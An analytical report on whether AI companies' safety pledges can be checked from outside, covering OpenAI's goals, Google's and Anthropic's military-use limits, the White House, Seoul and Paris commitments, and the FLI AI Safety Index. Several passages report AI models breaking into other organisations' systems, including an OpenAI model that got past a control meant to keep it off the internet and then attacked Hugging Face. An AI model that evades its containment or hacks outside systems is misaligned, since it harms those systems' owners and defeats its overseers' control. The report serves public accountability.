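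By the later accounts, managers were refusing the Superalignment team's requests for GPUs in early 2024, but an outsider using these methods at the time would have concluded that the program was healthy. In December 2023 the team had published a well-known paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It had famous leaders and about 25 staff, and OpenAI had publicly advertised for more. The refusals became public only because insiders talked about them.

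### OpenAI's current research goals

In October 2025 Altman announced new dated goals for OpenAI: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In the post, preserved by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, he also warned, "We may totally fail at this goal". OpenAI was then planning to spend $1.4 trillion on compute, according to the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

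On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's post had not defined the term, so outsiders can't tell whether this is the standard OpenAI had in mind a year earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that the announcement came a day after the company acknowledged another case of misaligned behavior. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had judged the goal by its own metrics.

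There is good evidence of a large change in how OpenAI works. By mid-August, its AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organization. Before June, the agents' total work had been less than the humans' total. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

It is less certain whether this amounts to an intern. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out uncertain cases. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That fits the definition, which allows human direction, and real interns need help too. But OpenAI set no pass mark, such as how often the system must succeed at a task of several days.

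OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report on November 18, which included data on the cost of agents compared with human labor. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents now completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models), so the system may do some of an intern's jobs very well and others poorly.

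OpenAI reports strong progress toward its 2028 goal of an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance both AI and alignment. The Superalignment team's plan was similar, but its automated researcher would have worked only on alignment. OpenAI's older goal of solving the core problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027 looks further off. In September, the company wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and could not assume that safety work would keep up with the models' abilities. It did not say how much of its compute, or of the automated researcher's time, would go to alignment.

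## Limits on military use at Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's compute pledge is hard to check partly because outsiders don't know the company's total compute. A promise never to do something looks easier to check, since one clear breach is enough to break it. Google made such a promise about weapons and surveillance in 2018 and withdrew it in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic kept a narrower promise after the US government threatened to punish it, and the government then punished the company.

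### Google's list of forbidden uses

In 2018, Google was developing AI to analyze drone footage for the US military under a program called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google published its AI Principles in June, days after confirming that it would not renew the contract, according to *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (CBS News).

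The principles included a list of things Google would not build, and *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* quotes the main items. Google ruled out weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies whose purpose goes against international law, and anything likely to cause "overall harm".

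Kelleher's headline called the list vague, and part of it was, since Google itself would decide what caused overall harm. The item on weapons was firmer, but it depended on a technology's principal purpose or implementation. A general-purpose model that can both summarize emails and suggest bombing targets has no single purpose. It isn't clear that the list covered even Project Maven, since software that labels objects in drone footage can help an operator kill people or avoid killing them. Many of the employees who had protested probably expected more than the wording guaranteed.

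### The revision of February 2025

In February 2025, Google replaced the list with three broad principles about innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It gave three main reasons in the post *Responsible AI*. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and international bodies had published frameworks that companies could follow. Google also believed that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

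Google now asks whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh potential risks". It also says it will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The first reason is somewhat convincing, because a company can hardly keep an army from using a tool that it sells to everyone. But that was a reason to rewrite the item on weapons, and Google could have kept a narrower ban, such as one on weapons that choose their own targets. Outsiders could have caught Google breaking the old list, at least in a clear case, but they can't do the same with the new test because Google weighs the benefits and risks itself.

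Google also didn't mention in the post that it had removed a list of forbidden uses. Anthropic's announcement a year later, when it dropped its promise to pause, had a similar omission. According to TurnTrout's *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote Google's post but has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles". TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in 2026.

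### Google's military work

Google took on some of its most disputed work while its 2018 list of forbidden uses was still in force. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that neither company may shut the services down or deny them to particular government bodies. Such terms leave Google little power to enforce its list. Google has said the work is not directed at sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence, but *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the project supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

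In April 2026, Google signed a contract with the Pentagon for classified work. It lets the military use Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the contract doesn't restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On May 1, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

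Google's leaders had defended such work at a staff meeting in January. According to Claw Times, Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the company's approach and thought it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments". That is a serious argument for providing technology to a democracy's military, but it doesn't explain why Google would accept every lawful use.

Turner had given Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight arrangements that Google could have offered instead. Hassabis referred him to policy staff, and nothing came of the proposal before Google signed. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

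Turner was one of several people to leave over military work. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June, and Sofia Liguori, the engineer in Biddle's article, resigned in October. Dean left in August, though he hasn't publicly given the contract as his reason. In Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), insiders describe a bruising fight over defense contracts. After protest and resignations in 2018, a contract ended and Google published a list of limits, but this time it kept the contract.

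Other companies have made similar reversals. OpenAI, which once banned military uses, announced a Pentagon deal on February 27, 2026, that it said protected limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Meta has also gone from banning military uses to seeking defense partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies.

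### Anthropic's refusal

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what went wrong. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

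In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so limiting Claude to lawful uses wouldn't protect Americans enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

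On February 24, 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3.

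### Two courts and the position now

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court blocked the measures in March and ruled on August 27 that they were illegal. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The court also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The government admitted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

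The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which considered the other law, from 2018, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the two judges in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description fits both Claude and the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's rivals.

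A better argument for the Pentagon is that a military faces uncertainty when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that the California court gave this uncertainty too little weight. The uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker one for forbidding contractors to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

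On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems, including from contractors' work on those systems. The court in California ruled against the much wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

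### Why the refusal is a costly signal

Anthropic knew about the threatened penalty before it refused. It told the California court that the full measures could cost it 50–100% of its defense-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the dispute. A company that cared only about its reputation for safety would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, perhaps with some reassuring language. So the refusal is much better evidence than any policy document could be that Anthropic cares about the two limits.

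The behavior of its rivals strengthens this evidence. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment, and Google signed two months later on terms that Turner considers weaker than OpenAI's. The comparison is imperfect because those companies may sincerely believe that elected governments should decide how to use AI in war. But they faced similar demands from the Pentagon, and only Anthropic took the penalty.

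There are reasons to discount the signal somewhat. Anthropic made the loss estimate while asking a court for protection, so it had an incentive to make the harm look large. The injunction also spared it much of the damage. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, and the refusal may well have attracted employees and customers. Still, Amodei couldn't have known in February that a court would step in, so publicity alone seems an unlikely motive.

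Anthropic's refusal was expensive, but it is weaker evidence that the company will keep its other promises. The same week, on February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published the new safety framework without its general promise to pause. Its limit on autonomous weapons may not be permanent, because Amodei's main argument was that today's models aren't reliable enough. If Claude becomes reliable enough, Anthropic could drop the limit without contradicting him.

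### Narrow limits and wide expectations

The strongest objection to praising Anthropic is that it gave up a lot to protect very little. The two limits don't cover most of what a military might do with AI. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticized the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the US campaign against Iran. The strike reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists pressed Amodei about Anthropic's possible role, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. But he said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

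The reported link doesn't establish what Claude did, or whether the strike would have happened without it. But Amodei's answer shows how little the limits cover. If Claude had recommended the school as a target and an officer had approved the strike, that would not have violated them.

The objection doesn't lessen what Anthropic sacrificed by refusing, so the refusal is still good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about the two limits. The refusal isn't evidence of restraint about war in general, though many people probably thought it was. The table gives a plausible reading of what each company's wording covers.

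| Use | Google's 2018 list | Google since 2025 | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon that kills without a human decision | Ruled out | Depends on benefits and risks | Ruled out |
| AI that suggests targets for an officer to approve | Probably ruled out, though Google could argue about a general-purpose model | Depends on benefits and risks | Allowed |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Ruled out if it violates international norms | Depends on benefits and risks, and on human rights principles | Ruled out |
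| Mass surveillance of foreigners | Ruled out if it violates international norms | Depends on benefits and risks, and on human rights principles | Not ruled out by the two limits |

Anthropic was open about how narrow its limits were. In his public refusal, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But someone who read only that an AI company had defied the Pentagon could easily have missed this.

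Anthropic also can't verify that the military respects even these limits. The California court found that they are purely contractual. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts to Claude, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. This lack of access helped the company in court, because it meant Anthropic couldn't sabotage the system. But it also means that Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if the Pentagon or a journalist revealed it.

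The Index recommends that Anthropic set stronger safeguards for military use. An easier first step would be to publish the main military uses it allows next to the two it forbids, so that people could object to them before a strike instead of afterwards. Anthropic could also define what counts as a human decision. An officer who approves a list of targets in seconds and one who studies each target for an hour both seem to satisfy the limit as Amodei described it.

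## Pledges made at the White House and in Seoul

Google and Anthropic each wrote their own limits on military use, so the limits are hard to compare. Since 2023, governments have also persuaded groups of companies to sign identical lists of promises. The most detailed study of such a list found public evidence for only about half of what 16 companies had promised the White House. The companies may have kept the other half too, since they had never promised to publish evidence for most of it.

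### The eight commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. Red-team their models, using both employees and outsiders, for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking.
2. Share information about risks with governments and each other.
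3. Protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images.
6. Report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and help students, workers and citizens adapt to AI.

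Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies hadn't said how red-teaming results would affect decisions to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its pledge. The companies also said they would release model weights only when they intended to, but didn't say how they would decide.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any available at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 had promised very little about its models. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

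### How researchers scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an excerpt from the original text. For the commitment on model weights, for example, the questions were whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

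The researchers accepted only information that a company had deliberately published by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and safety policies. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis didn't count. They collected the main documents for each company, then used an AI search tool to look for others and read what it found.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. A company got 1 if its documents were sufficient evidence and 0 if they weren't or if the search found nothing. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so this is roughly midway between guessing and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. The scorers disagreed mostly because the commitments were so vague.

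A company's total is the share of the 30 indicators it met. Each indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while rewards for reporting flaws have two and make up 7%.

Scoring the pledges took considerable interpretation. For example, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", so the researchers had to decide what "empowering" meant. They required a company to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Google met the standard because it had made trust and safety assessments part of its process for launching models, and Inflection because it had authorized its team to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, scored 0, though several of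 them might have passed under a slightly looser standard.

### The results

The average score was 52% in the final version of the study and 53% in an earlier one. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, meeting four.

| When the company signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
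| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Anthropic would have tied with OpenAI if a single indicator had been scored differently. The 14-indicator gap between OpenAI and Adobe is much harder to explain by disagreements about wording.

The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The Forum's members may behave better, but their scores may also be higher because they are mostly the companies the White House had in mind when it drafted the list, and because they can afford to employ people to write about safety.

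Wang and colleagues found that the companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. The average implies that Google and Amazon met one each, because 17% of the 48 possible points is about 8. Only Anthropic had publicly mentioned a program against insider threats.

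There was also little public evidence that companies had kept some of their other promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two that had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk in the commitments. None of the 16 companies got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

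By contrast, every company reported on what its models could do. This is weak evidence that the White House influenced anyone, since companies have to describe a model's abilities to sell it.

### What a zero means

A company that did the work without disclosing it gets the same zero as a company that didn't do it. An outsider can therefore learn more from a zero when the company would probably have publicized the work.

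Suppose that 50 out of 100 companies have a program to catch employees who steal weights, but only 10 of them mention it publicly. Those 10 get the point and the other 90 get zero, even though 40 of the 90 have a program. An outsider who sees that a company got zero should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it has a program only from 50% to 44%.

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and that 45 of them say so. The other 55 companies get a zero, and only five of those have such a program, so a zero lowers the chance that a company has one from 50% to 9%.

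The study's two lowest averages were 17% for protecting model weights and 34% for rewarding people who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero on rewards. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they protect their weights, so the 17% may greatly understate what they do. The low score on rewards is more damning, because a reward can't attract reports unless people know about it.

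The need for secrecy about weights only partly excuses companies for publishing little, though. At least one company had published enough to meet each of the three indicators, so the others could probably publish as much without helping anyone steal the weights.

The study also uses the same list for companies that make very different products. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies got all four points automatically because they don't make models that produce either. Palantir, which mainly builds software around other companies' models, earned four of its 11 points this way. Yet it got zero for protecting model weights, although Wang and colleagues concede that this commitment seems inappropriate for companies that largely don't develop models.

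Late signers had less time to produce evidence. Apple had about five months between signing and the cutoff date, which may account for some of its poor result. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the companies that signed in September 2023. They averaged less than 45%, compared with 69% for those that signed in July, even though both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices were closer to the commitments.

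### Points that companies may not deserve

A point can be as misleading as a zero, because the researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even if a company also did something contradictory. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some sexual exploitation of children.

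OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, although the evidence covers the period when its managers were reportedly refusing the Superalignment team's requests for GPUs. The team published good research, so the point was fair by the study's rules, but those rules exclude journalism, which is how the refusals became known.

The researchers reasonably argued that counting only a company's own publications lets every company control its score, and that no company loses points because a reporter happened to investigate it. But this method measures what companies disclosed about their conduct, and a company can do more or less than it says.

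The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman was harsher about the quality of the work. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first commitments, he judged that most companies were technically meeting most of them, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people to find flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a test the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

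Stein-Perlman also criticized OpenAI for excluding problems with its models from its rewards program. The study gave OpenAI both points on that subject. OpenAI may have changed the program in the months between the two assessments, or the researchers may have applied a looser standard than he did. The wording is vague enough that both verdicts are defensible.

The testing itself had a similar problem. OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4o, as it had promised, but Transformer cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal tests into one week. In that report, a whistleblower said staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

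### Better promises

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no scores leave out detail, that their search wasn't exhaustive because companies delete documents or make them hard to find, and that they judged each company mainly by its flagship model. They also question whether such general commitments mean much. Their evidence is almost two years old, so the scores shouldn't be read as current grades.

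They first recommend that a commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Instead of promising to empower a safety team, for example, a company could promise to publish the team's size and the kinds of launch it can block.

They also recommend different commitments for different kinds of companies, since a business that only uses other developers' models has no weights to secure.

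Finally, they want commitments that the public can verify. Six months after signing, each company could publish a report saying what it had done about each commitment and, ideally, what it wouldn't have done without the pledge. This seems the most useful of the three proposals and would take little effort. Companies could get credit for work they hadn't publicized, and they would have to explain why they had nothing to report on a commitment. They could still describe security in general terms.

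### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Each company made at least one promise that outsiders could check, which was to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Magic and Naver published theirs later in 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft did so by the deadline, the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then, which it planned to update within three months but did not update until August. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the signers that had published nothing comparable by the summit.

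This record is mixed, but outsiders know what it is. They only had to check whether a dated document existed, which didn't require devising 30 indicators. The promise probably had some effect, since several companies published their first frameworks only days before the summit.

The signers also made a much more consequential promise, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and can move them. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its general promise to pause fits badly with the spirit of what it signed in Seoul, though it would be hard to show that the decision violated the wording.

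Google faced the best-known complaint under the Seoul commitments. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Google published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one near the end of April. In August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its pledge. They objected to the delay and said Google had not made clear whether governments had been involved in testing. Google confirmed that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute access to the model only after the release.

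Google answered that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. It had also described the March version as experimental, which is a weak defense because millions of people could use the model and its risks didn't depend on its label. But the signers had promised transparency without saying they would publish documents on the day of release, and they had promised to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". Google fell short of what most readers would expect from the promise, but the wording is so loose that it's hard to say Google broke it.

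### The Joint Commitment of 2026

The next White House pledge followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into other organizations' computer systems. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a short document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", since "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.

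Five of the six signers were chief executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The sixth was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All six companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, among the first signers in 2023, did not sign this time.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of controls and audits:

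1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure problems are fixed.

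The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, and that they were committed to them regardless.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump defended self-policing by arguing that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. If he is right, the outside auditors in the third layer will also struggle.

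People at the meeting disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start" and Zuckerberg also presented it as a beginning, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord may not require much that is new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signers had already adopted several of the practices. Leading developers had internal controls before the summer's break-ins, but the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face got past one meant to keep it off the internet. The harder question is therefore whether controls work, and the second and third layers are meant to check that.

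On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before that attack. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them. That alone could make the accord valuable, if the committee's members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Critics mostly focused on how much the companies can decide for themselves. Wheeler (2026) argued in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw the accord as in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, although it left other questions open.

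The most specific objection came from Desai (2026), who argued in *Schellman CEO* that the signers never defined who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire the firm that designed its controls to examine only a few of them, another could give an unconnected firm wide access, and both could say they had kept the promise. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so it would profit from stricter rules, but her objection is correct.

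Anthropic can plausibly claim to have already met the third layer because of METR's October assessment. However, METR measured the pace of Anthropic's research rather than testing whether the company's controls work. The accord gives outsiders no rule for deciding whether this assessment is close enough to count.

Trump said at the time that he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and planned to name an "AI czar" within days. Neither would necessarily check what the companies do. More than five weeks after the signing, Desai was still urging the signers to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors and on what their reports should disclose.

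### Is the new pledge easier to check?

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Red-teaming for a long list of risks, including nuclear threats and self-replication | Monitoring in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | 2023 |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside red-teamers, and rewards for reporting flaws | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | 2026, if companies name the assessor |
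| Responsibility inside the company | "Empowering" trust and safety teams | A team that checks the controls, and an independent board committee | 2026 |
| Theft of model weights | Security measures and limits on access | Not mentioned in the four layers | 2023 |
| Information for the public | Reports on abilities, limits and safety tests | Not mentioned in the four layers | 2023 |

The board committee is the easiest part of the new pledge to check, because an outsider can look up whether a company has one and who its members are. But the four layers have no deadlines, so a company that hasn't yet formed its committee isn't late.

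The more serious weakness of the 2026 accord is that its signers didn't promise to show the public any findings. They wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence, but the auditors report to the board. In 2023, by contrast, the companies promised to tell the public about their models, and outsiders could later score what they published. If researchers repeated the 2025 study on the 2026 accord, they could count committees and perhaps auditors, but they would probably learn less about whether models are safe.

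Nvidia's signature also shows again the problem with giving every company the same list. Nvidia develops some models, but its main business is selling chips to the companies that train the most powerful ones. A promise about whom it sells to, or how it helps monitor the use of chips, would have suited it better.

Still, the public can read the accord. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August the White House had agreed on another voluntary framework with leading AI companies and kept its text private. Without the text, outsiders can't judge whether a company has kept its promises.

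### The Paris Call

On November 9, six weeks after the White House accord, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta, which had signed in Washington, did not sign, nor did the United States or China.

The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents, a step that the four layers of the White House accord don't cover. These alerts could be useful because a break-in at one company may reveal a weakness in other companies' models. Outsiders could test the promise after the next incident by asking when the other signers heard about it.

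The Paris Call is weaker on outside testing, which the signers promised only "where appropriate", so a company could refuse all outside tests by saying they were never appropriate. In Washington the companies promised independent assessments without that exception. Neither pledge set a date for the first assessment, and the Paris Call also set no common limits on risk, so a tester would have no agreed standard for failing a model.

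## The AI Safety Index and independent audits

When researchers scored the 2023 White House pledges, they counted only what companies had published about themselves. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI, also uses journalism, test results and a survey. A panel of experts grades the companies on this evidence. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+.

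The order of the top three companies holds up well when checked, but the exact grades change easily. Public evidence can't settle some important questions, such as how well a company protects its model weights. An independent reviewer has to see the company's private records to answer those. Anthropic began to allow this in a limited form in 2026.

### How the Institute arrives at a grade

The Institute graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Its researchers collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. They preferred the companies' own documents but also used news reports, outside research and the models' scores on safety benchmarks. In April they sent each company 35 questions about practices that are rarely public, such as how it handles whistleblowers and uses models internally before release. Anthropic,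 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

The researchers sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- **Current harms** (9): benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): how well the published policy identifies, measures and limits risks, and who is in charge of it.
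- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10): openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation.

Seven volunteers then graded the companies. Most are professors, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Each reviewer graded only domains within their expertise, on an absolute scale from A to F, and decided how much each indicator should count. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

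| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
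| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Institute's text doesn't always match its tables. In one place, the Institute writes that OpenAI received a C+ overall, but the tables show a C. It also writes that no company scored above a C- in existential safety, but the highest grade in that category is a D+.

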